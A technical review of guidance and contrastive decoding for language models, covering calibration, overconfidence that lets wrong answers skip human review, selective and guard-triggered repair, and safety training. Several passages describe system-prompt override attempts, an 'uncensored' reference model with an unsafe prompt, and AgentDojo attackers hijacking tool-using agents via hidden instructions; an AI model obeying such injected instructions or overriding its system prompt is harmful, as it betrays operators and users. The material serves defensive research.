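Pfrommer and colleagues' limit on mode collapse doesn't apply to language models either, because they have no starting noise to keep samples apart. As γ grows, the probability at each step concentrates on the token with the highest ratio between the two predictions. In the first example of guided decoding, "Sorry" reaches about 99% at γ = 5. A plausibility threshold restricts which tokens are eligible, but nearly all the probability can still go to one of them.

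## Does it make models overconfident?

Guided decoding can make a model overconfident, but it can also lower the model's confidence or reverse its answer. The outcome depends on how the model would answer under the reference prompt. Almost nobody seems to have measured these effects for a contrast between two prompts, so most of the evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments on related methods.

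### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration is different from accuracy. If 10% of patients have an illness, a test that gives every patient a 10% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor tell who is ill.

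The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. ECE does not show whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so researchers often report a ranking measure too. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) stresses this limitation of ECE.

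A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to the tokens in its answer, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a confidence figure written in its response. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that neural networks usually err towards overconfidence.

Guidance changes token probabilities directly. It also changes how often repeated samples agree, a measure of confidence that is useless under greedy decoding. When a model states its confidence as a figure, that figure is part of the reply, so guidance could exaggerate the system prompt's effect on it. A prompt that asks for caution might produce too much hedging, and one that asks for an authoritative tone might produce too much certainty. This is a guess based on how the method works, not a measured result.

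### A yes-or-no answer

For a question with two possible answers, the effect on token probabilities is easy to calculate. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The constant in the guided rule is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

guided log-odds = γ × instructed log-odds − (γ − 1) × reference log-odds

Suppose the instructed model gives "Yes" a well-calibrated probability of 70%, a log-odds of 0.85. The table shows the guided probability of "Yes" for three references.

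| Probability of "Yes" under the reference | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 38% | 14% |

If the reference is undecided, guidance multiplies the log-odds by γ. The answer is still "Yes" and still right 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 14 points at γ = 2 and by 23 at γ = 3. If the reference also gives "Yes" a probability of 70%, guidance has no effect. If the reference gives "Yes" 90%, the guided log-odds at γ = 2 are 2 × 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.50, and the model switches to "No" with 62% confidence. If "Yes" is still right 70% of the time on such questions, "No" is right only 30% of the time, yet the model's confidence in "No" rises to 86% at γ = 3.

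In these cases, guidance counts the instruction's effect twice. The instruction moved the model from 50% to 70%, or from 90% down to 70%, and guidance at γ = 2 applies the same move again. If the first move was the right size, repeating it is an error. But if the instructed model had been underconfident, so that its 70% answers were right 84% of the time, guidance against a reference at 50% would improve its calibration.

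Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides every log-odds by one constant chosen on test data. If the reference always gives the answers equal probability, dividing by γ restores the original log-odds. But temperature scaling can't correct an answer that strengthening has reversed, because it never changes which answer ranks first.

The same reversal can happen when contrasting two models, as in the earlier "unicorn" example. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this "obvious blindness" in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*.

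When the two predictions nearly agree, strengthening the instruction is less safe than the table suggests, because a real reply has thousands of possible tokens and small differences between the predictions may be mostly noise. Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the effect of a supplied document, has this problem. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) warns that too much amplification disrupts the text when the predictions with and without the document already agree. *AdaCAD* (2024) found that a fixed strength can reduce performance when the document conflicts with the model's memory on some questions but not others.

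### What researchers have measured

The closest test of the two-way formula comes from a vision-language model. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, asked a compressed version of LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. The right answer was "Yes" for half of them. As a reference, they used the same picture with added noise, which made the model answer "No" almost every time. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers.

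| Reference picture | Reference alone | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 0.3 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 52.1 | 57.8 |
| Less noise | 11.4 | 42.1 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 51.0 |

As the formula predicts, subtracting a reference that favours "No" pushes the model towards "Yes", and the more one-sided reference pushes harder. With heavy noise, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.2% at γ = 2, while the scores became more spread out. This pattern is consistent with overconfidence, although the spread of scores doesn't measure calibration. *CONCOR* (2026) tested the same kind of contrast on LLaVA and found that it increased the right answer's advantage on only 41.6% of samples, so on most questions the added confidence went to wrong answers.

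*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) comes closest to a direct test for text. It compares greedy decoding with several contrastive methods, none of which contrasts two prompts. Its score measures how well discarding the least certain outputs removes the worst ones. The score is 100 when ranking outputs by certainty also ranks them perfectly by quality, and negative when certainty tends to be higher for worse outputs.

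Contrasting a large model with a small one gave inconsistent results. When confidence was measured by the probability of the whole output, Llama 2 7B's average score barely changed, but Llama 3 8B's fell from 23.6 to −19.1. Average token entropy was a more robust measure for Llama 3, whose score fell from 22.4 to 15.4. Hashimoto and colleagues think the method is very sensitive to which two models are paired.

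Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DoLa, which contrasts different layers of one model. On trivia questions, it cut average token entropy by 40% to 60% in all three models, but the ranking score changed by less than two points. The models looked much more certain, but their confidence separated good answers from bad ones about as well as before. Hashimoto and colleagues call such scores overconfident, though proving this would require comparing them with accuracy. On Llama 2, the two-model contrast nearly doubled entropy on the same questions.

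A well-tuned contrast can also improve the probabilities. Chang and colleagues measured the perplexity of correct answers, which rises sharply when a model is confident in a wrong answer. On CommonsenseQA, subtracting a 70-million-parameter model from a 6.9-billion-parameter one lowered perplexity from 8.4 to 6.2, while accuracy rose only from 65.8% to 67.1%. They chose the best strength for each dataset, and their formula, like the one Zhong and colleagues use, also shrinks the logits. Some of the gain may therefore come from softer probabilities rather than from the contrast.

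*Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports ECE for a contrast used to score whether statements are true, not to choose words. The score assumes that true and false statements are equally common. Its ECE was 0.1 when they were and 0.4 when the mix was very uneven. Supplying the real proportions reduced ECE to as little as 0.04. So even a useful contrast gives badly calibrated probabilities when it assumes the wrong baseline.

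Evidence about repeated samples comes from video. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) had the model Cosmos3-Super generate 32 videos of a die roll at each of seven guidance settings. They measured the share of rolls that would have to change for all six faces to come up equally often. This share was 0.17 at the weakest setting, 0.31 at the default and 0.51 at the strongest, though it didn't rise at every step. A fair die rolled so few times would score nearly 0.2 by chance, so the results at the weakest setting were consistent with fair rolls. But a third of the videos at that setting showed no readable result, compared with almost none at higher settings. From moderate guidance upwards, the die hardly ever landed on six.

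### Overconfidence in longer replies

Two further papers bear on long replies, but only indirectly, since neither tests guidance.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, apply calibration to whole passages. A model is entropy calibrated if

average of −log p(model's own text) = average of −log p(human text)

If the left side is smaller than the right, the model is overconfident and its text tends to be repetitive. If it is larger, the text tends to be incoherent. The tests covered models of up to 72 billion parameters and passages of up to 1,024 tokens. In models without chat training, the left side was too large and grew as the text went on. Lowering the temperature or training the model to follow instructions reduced it, but both also made human text less probable under the model. The largest instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

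Guidance usually lowers token entropy, so it would probably lower a large chat model's entropy further. A short test might not show this because, as Ahmed and Singh point out, even a very accurate model can develop a large entropy mismatch over a long text.

The other paper, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), offers a reason why narrow decoding might inflate confidence. It introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. When asked for ranges that should contain the answer 99% of the time, small commercial models gave ranges that contained it about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, ranges built from token probabilities contained the answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for stated ranges. But *Just Ask for Calibration* had found that the stated confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was better calibrated than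 their token probabilities, so neither measure is reliably better.

They attribute the overconfidence to the model following one line of reasoning and no longer accounting for the alternatives. Suppose one line leads to answer A with 95% confidence and another leads to B with 95% confidence. The model ends up with 95% confidence in whichever answer it reaches, even if the two lines were equally plausible at the start. Sampling many chains would reveal the uncertainty, but greedy decoding always produces the same chain.

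Guidance could hide some of that doubt. If the first line has a 60% chance with the instruction and 50% with the reference, guidance at γ = 3 raises its chance to 77%. The share of samples that answer A rises from 59% to 74%, although the model has no new information about the question.

This remains a hypothesis. Epstein and colleagues report no experiment that varies how narrow the decoding is. The inequality in their theorem about averaging several chains is reversed, but the corrected version supports their conclusion that averaging reduces overconfidence.

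### Why safety systems depend on it

Operators can use a model's confidence to decide when a person should check an answer. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) calls calibration a key tool for knowing when a model should abstain or defer to an expert.

Suppose a system sends any answer with less than 80% confidence to a human, and 1,000 answers each have a well-calibrated confidence of 70%. Without guidance, a person checks all of them. If the operator strengthens the safety prompt with guidance at γ = 2, and the reference is evenly split, confidence rises to 84% and all 1,000 answers skip the human check, including 300 wrong ones.

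An overall calibration score could hide overconfidence on some questions. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* warns that calibration in one field can be much worse than the average. A safety prompt changes predictions mainly on sensitive questions. If these make up 5% of traffic and the model is overconfident by 14 points on them but perfectly calibrated on the rest, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.007.

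### Reading confidence from the unguided prediction

One simple remedy is to choose tokens with guidance but take the confidence from the instructed prediction at γ = 1. This adds no passes through the model, because guidance already computes that prediction. If the reply begins with "Yes" or "No", a calibrated 70% for "Yes" stays at 70% at any guidance strength. If guidance reversed the answer to "No", the system would record 30% confidence in it, which is a good reason for human review.

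The remedy is less reliable later in a reply, because the unguided prediction is then conditioned on text that guidance has already shaped. Both runs must continue the same text. Otherwise a difference in scores could come from the different text, as *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) notes for contrasts between pictures.

In the earlier arithmetic example, guidance made a rare wrong digit common. Suppose the final answer depends on that digit, and the model assigns 99% probability to whatever answer matches its working. Its unguided probability for the final answer is then 99% at every guidance strength, while accuracy falls from about 97% to 84% at γ = 2 and 46% at γ = 3.

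The unguided probability of the wrong digit was only 3%, so a system that recorded this probability for every token could in principle catch the mistake. But a long reply contains many harmless unlikely tokens, such as unusual word choices, and the wrong digit would be hard to pick out among them.

A safer check is to generate several replies without guidance and count how many reach the same answer, but this takes more computation. Asking the model to state its confidence takes less, though the request should probably go in a separate, unguided conversation. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the direction inside a model that tracks its accuracy with the one that tracks its stated confidence. The two were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (a cosine similarity of 0.26), but opposed when it solved the problem and rated its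 confidence together (−0.63).

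## Can the costs be reduced?

Guiding the model less frequently seems to help more than refining the guidance. Some methods guide only the tokens the model is unsure about, and others guide only after a reply fails a check. Both approaches keep much of the benefit with smaller drawbacks, though most of the experiments measure reasoning or question answering. In the main exception, which tested harmful replies, a written self-criticism worked better than a contrast. If an operator can retrain the model, training it to follow system prompts also works better than guidance.

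### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

In image generation, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2024) limited guidance to a middle range of noise levels, a method called interval guidance. They found that guidance harmed the images at the noisiest steps and made little difference at the last ones, so skipping it at both ends improved the images and saved computation. Sadat and colleagues note that interval guidance restores variety but still gives oversaturated images at high guidance strengths.

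Text has no noise level to show which steps matter, so Yang and colleagues use entropy instead:

1. The model predicts the next token as usual, and the software calculates the entropy of that prediction.
2. If the entropy is no higher than a threshold τ (tau), the software picks a token without guidance.
3. If the entropy is above τ, the software temporarily adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the end of the text and runs the model on those extra tokens.
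4. The prediction after "OUTPUT ERROR" becomes the reference, and the software applies the guided rule at γ = 1.5.
5. The software picks a token, removes the extra words and moves on.

This also saves memory. A model caches its intermediate results for the text so far, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new token. Ordinary guidance needs two caches because the two prompts differ from the start. Here the two predictions share everything except the last two words, so one cache is enough.

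The table gives results at τ = 1.0. The averages cover the same general, scientific, mathematical and programming tests as before, and the third column gives the share of tokens guided in those tests.

| Model | Average, unguided | Average, selective | Tokens guided | AIME 2024, unguided | AIME 2024, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 69.9 | 12.7% | 54.2 | 62.9 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 4.5% | 60.0 | 71.3 |
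| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 9.8% | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 84.9 | 10.3% | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 89.7 | 13.1% | 79.6 | 82.9 |

Every model improved on both measures, including Qwen3-32B, which had lost accuracy when guidance applied to every token. The extra time also nearly disappeared. Qwen3-14B took 4,551 seconds to finish a set of five benchmarks, compared with 4,547 without guidance and 12,411 with guidance on every token.

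Some of these gains may be due to chance. At τ = 2.0, the software guided only about one in 10,000 of Ling's tokens on AIME, yet the score was five points higher than without guidance. So few changes are unlikely to have caused that increase, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance, and the Qwen models' gains on AIME are all smaller. But selective guidance scored higher than no guidance in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and threshold on AIME, which is fairly convincing evidence that it helps overall.

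It is less clear why the method works. Replacing "OUTPUT ERROR" with "OUTPUT CORRECT", or even with "apple", still improved accuracy over no guidance, though by less. Yang and colleagues do not explain this. Some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model's predictions where they are uncertain, regardless of which reference text is used.

The tests covered reasoning and programming. The method would need changes before it could strengthen a safety rule, because both predictions use the same system prompt and much of the prompt's effect cancels out. An operator would need a reference prediction made either without the rule, which brings back the second cache, or with an added phrase that tells the model to ignore its rules.

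The entropy threshold is also a problem. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most log 2, or about 0.69, so if a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", a threshold of 1.0 would never trigger guidance on that choice. Lowering the threshold would help with close decisions, but not when the model confidently breaks the rule.

### Varying the strength

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *SPREG*, adjust the strength of guidance as well as its timing. Their software looks for sudden spikes in entropy, which must reach at least 2.0 and stand well above the average of the last ten tokens. It then guides between one and three tokens and leaves the next 30 alone. The strength is

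γ = base × (1 + β(H − μ)/μ) × step factor ÷ (1 + r), up to a fixed maximum

Here H is the current entropy, μ is its recent average, β is a constant and r is the number of repairs so far. The base is 1.5 for reasoning steps and 1.8 for actions and conclusions, which the software recognises from words such as "therefore". Dividing by 1 + r can bring γ below 1 after a few repairs, and the rule then moves the prediction towards the reference instead of away from it.

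On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B solved 23 of 30 problems with this method and 17 without it, which is the 20-point gain in the paper's abstract. Across all seven benchmarks, the number of correct answers rose only from 939 to 948 out of 1,744, and the model did slightly worse on GPQA and MATH-500. The software made 37,222 repairs, about 21 per question, to get those nine extra answers.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't fix a mistake the model makes confidently, because the entropy never spikes. They didn't test safety instructions, but the method would have the same weakness if a model confidently ignored one.

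### Amplifying part of the difference

Adaptive projected guidance, which Sadat and colleagues developed to reduce oversaturation, keeps guidance at every step but changes what it amplifies. Its projection step weakens the main source of oversaturation, the parallel part of the difference between the two predictions. Rescaling caps the overall size of the difference. Reverse momentum subtracts a fraction of the differences from earlier steps, so that guidance doesn't keep pushing in the same direction.

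They tested the method on EDM2-S, an ImageNet model, at γ = 4. In the table, recall estimates how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover, so higher is better.

| Guidance | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive projected | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Without projection | 6.63 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Without rescaling | 7.93 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
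| Without reverse momentum | 6.85 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Projection controls colour most effectively, while capping the size improves FID and variety the most. The adjustments take less than half a millisecond per step on Stable Diffusion XL, where one pass through the network takes about 130 milliseconds, but the method still needs the second pass.

The experiments cover only images, but the cap would be easy to adapt to text. Suppose the software caps the ratio between a token's two probabilities at 5. In the earlier example, the scrap of code had a probability of 0.001 and a ratio of 100. At γ = 3, the cap would reduce its weight from 10 to 0.025, far below the 2.7 for "Sorry". Unlike a plausibility threshold, the cap wouldn't discard a refusal that starts out unlikely. If the safety prompt raised the probability of "Sorry" from 0.005 to 0.05, its capped weight would be 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, still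 higher than the weight of "Sure" if that stayed at 0.93.

Projection is harder to adapt. Multiplying all the logits by one number changes the temperature, so the parallel part of the difference acts like a temperature change. If the software weights tokens by their probability when it calculates this part, removing it makes the covariance in the earlier entropy formula zero, and raising γ slightly would no longer narrow the choice of words.

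But projection could also remove the safety benefit. When there are only two possible tokens, any change to their logits multiplies the gap between them by some number. The whole difference is then parallel, so projection cancels the guidance completely. Projected guidance might keep stories varied, but it would have no effect when the only choice is between "Sorry" and "Sure".

### Contrasting with a weaker model

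Another option is to change the reference. For images, Karras and colleagues (2024) replaced the prediction from a blank prompt with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same model, given the same description. The difference between the two predictions then reflects the weaker model's mistakes more than the description. This can improve image quality without the usual loss of variety.

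Li and colleagues' original contrast between a large and a small language model works similarly. For safety, the weaker model should be less safe rather than less capable. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CARE* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, subtracting the predictions of an "uncensored" version of the model that they also gave an unsafe system prompt. They used the same rule as Zhong and colleagues, with α between 0 and 1, and first applied it to every token.

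Raising α from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%, but it made the text much worse. An AI judge compared each reply with one from GPT-4o. Among replies that needed no correction, Qwen's won 64.5% of the time at α = 0 and almost never at α = 1.

This shows what happens at an extreme setting, since α = 1 corresponds to an infinite γ. The formula also has no plausibility threshold, so where the two models nearly agree and their logits nearly cancel, random sampling would pick almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore have come from nonsensical replies, which are rarely harmful.

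A better reference prompt avoids the need for a second model. Dong and colleagues subtracted an opposite prompt, which let their assistants answer more permitted questions but left them poorly protected against users who disguised forbidden ones.

### Intervening only after a check fails

Hu and colleagues then limited the contrast to replies that needed it. Their software holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user, and a separate guard model checks the reply every 20 tokens. If the guard model finds unsafe content, the software deletes the hidden tokens and rewrites them with the contrast, up to five times, so the user sees only the corrected text.

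| α | γ | Harmful replies | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.06% | 58.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 9.76% | 56.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.17% | 57.7 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 7.32% | 54.5 |
| 1 | infinite | 4.57% | 49.6 |

At α = 1, limiting the contrast in this way kept the quality score at 49.6, compared with 0.01 when the contrast applied to every token. It also produced fewer harmful replies. This is the clearest evidence that an operator can greatly reduce the loss of quality from a safety contrast by using it only where necessary.

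The contrast itself contributed little at moderate strengths. Setting γ = 2 lowered the harmful share by less than one percentage point compared with α = 0, where the software tries again without any contrast.

Hu and colleagues got a better result by changing the text instead of the probabilities. When the guard model flags the reply, the software prompts the model to criticise what it has just written and inserts the criticism, which begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", into the reply. This lowered the harmful share to 4.53%, with a quality score of 56.0. Inserting only the opening phrase lowered the harmful share to 6.09%, which is still lower than with the contrast at γ = 4.

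The remaining cost is delay. With the self-criticism method, users waited for an average of 57 hidden tokens per reply. Holding back more text reduced harmful replies to about 1%, at an average wait of 120 tokens, but quality slowly declined. With a small buffer, allowing more attempts stopped reducing the share of harmful replies at about 4.5%. An operator also needs a guard model that can detect violations of the specific rule. A general harm detector might not flag a medical assistant for stating a dose that its system prompt forbids.

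*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions about a supplied passage, where context-aware decoding can replace correct answers with wrong ones. In one example, a passage reports that a basketball team won 111 games in a row. Qwen3-8B answered "111" with ordinary sampling but "two" with context-aware decoding.

The software first generates an answer normally and keeps it if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it generates an answer without the passage to get the model's answer from memory. It then tries up to two contrastive methods and takes the first answer the passage supports. It rejects any replacement that repeats the answer from memory when the passage better supports a different one. The table gives average scores for six models.

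| Method | Passages that contradict the model | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Accept or Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding gained 1.3 points by fixing unsupported answers but lost 3.4 by changing supported ones. Checking for supported answers and keeping them removes that loss and makes a higher contrast strength safer. When Lee and colleagues raised the contrast strength with this check in place, scores on contradictory passages rose, while scores on ordinary passages stayed above those of plain sampling.

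The contrast contributed more here than in CARE. Replacing it with fresh answers under a stricter prompt lowered scores by 3.0 points on average. The quality of the check also mattered. In a separate comparison, context-aware decoding gained 3.6 points when the passage check chose which answers to replace, but 1.4 when the model checked its own answers, less than the 1.7 gained by replacing every answer.

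These tests involve short factual answers, which a program can search for in the passage. An operator could build a similar check for a banned word or a secret access code. No such check exists for a rule against encouraging self-harm, so the operator would again depend on a guard model.

### Training the behaviour in

Training avoids the second pass, and Mu and colleagues compared it with guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first used supervised training on about 151,000 conversations, which included attempts to override a system prompt. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In about 10,000 of the pairs, the preferred reply came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from Mistral 7B, which disobeys system prompts more often.

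| Test | Original model | Guidance, best strength | Supervised training | DPO | Both kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 47.3 | 57.7 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
| Distractors | 61.9 | 78.8 | 29.2 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
| S-RULES | 54.9 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 83.2 |
| TensorTrust | 55.5 | 61.0 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 78.5 |
| S-IFEval | 66.2 | 77.2 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 |

The original model's scores are lower than those at γ = 1 in the paper's guidance test, by seven points on S-RULES. This may be because the test kept its plausibility threshold on at γ = 1. If so, much of the apparent gain from guidance on S-RULES came from the threshold.

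Combining supervised training and DPO worked best overall, and its advantage over guidance was largest on S-RULES and TensorTrust, where users try to break the rules. Like guidance, DPO alone helped mostly with distractors and uncontested instructions, and it lowered the score on TensorTrust. Supervised training alone cut the score on distractors by more than half. So training has side effects too, and a developer needs a good mixture of data to avoid them.

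Mu and colleagues also ran the easiest tasks from AgentDojo, where a model uses software tools while attackers try to hijack it with hidden instructions. The original model carried out 4.2% of the attackers' tasks and 24.9% of the users' tasks. After both kinds of training, it carried out none of the attackers' tasks and 28.2% of the users'. On these tasks, better security didn't make the model less useful. The comparison doesn't cover mathematics, variety or calibration, so training may have drawbacks that don't show up here.

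A developer can also use guidance to create the training data. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated replies to about 250,000 user requests by contrasting a chat model with the same model before chat training. They used the pure contrast, equivalent to an infinite γ, with a plausibility threshold, and then trained other models on the replies. These models need only one pass per token, and the developer computes the contrast only once, when generating the data.

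This worked better than training on the chat model's ordinary replies. All nine combinations of teacher and student improved on AlpacaEval. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose from 69.5% to 76.0% with Gemma 3 27B as its teacher. Part of the improvement may reflect longer answers, because one combination did worse once the scoring corrected for length. On MT-Bench, only five of the nine improved.

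Ichinose and colleagues did not consider whether the replies were harmful and left safety for future work. A developer could adapt their method to safety by generating replies with a strengthened system prompt, removing needless refusals and wrong answers, and training the model on the rest. An operator running guidance live can't filter replies this way. But the training would fix the strength in advance, so an operator who wanted a firmer rule would have to retrain the model.
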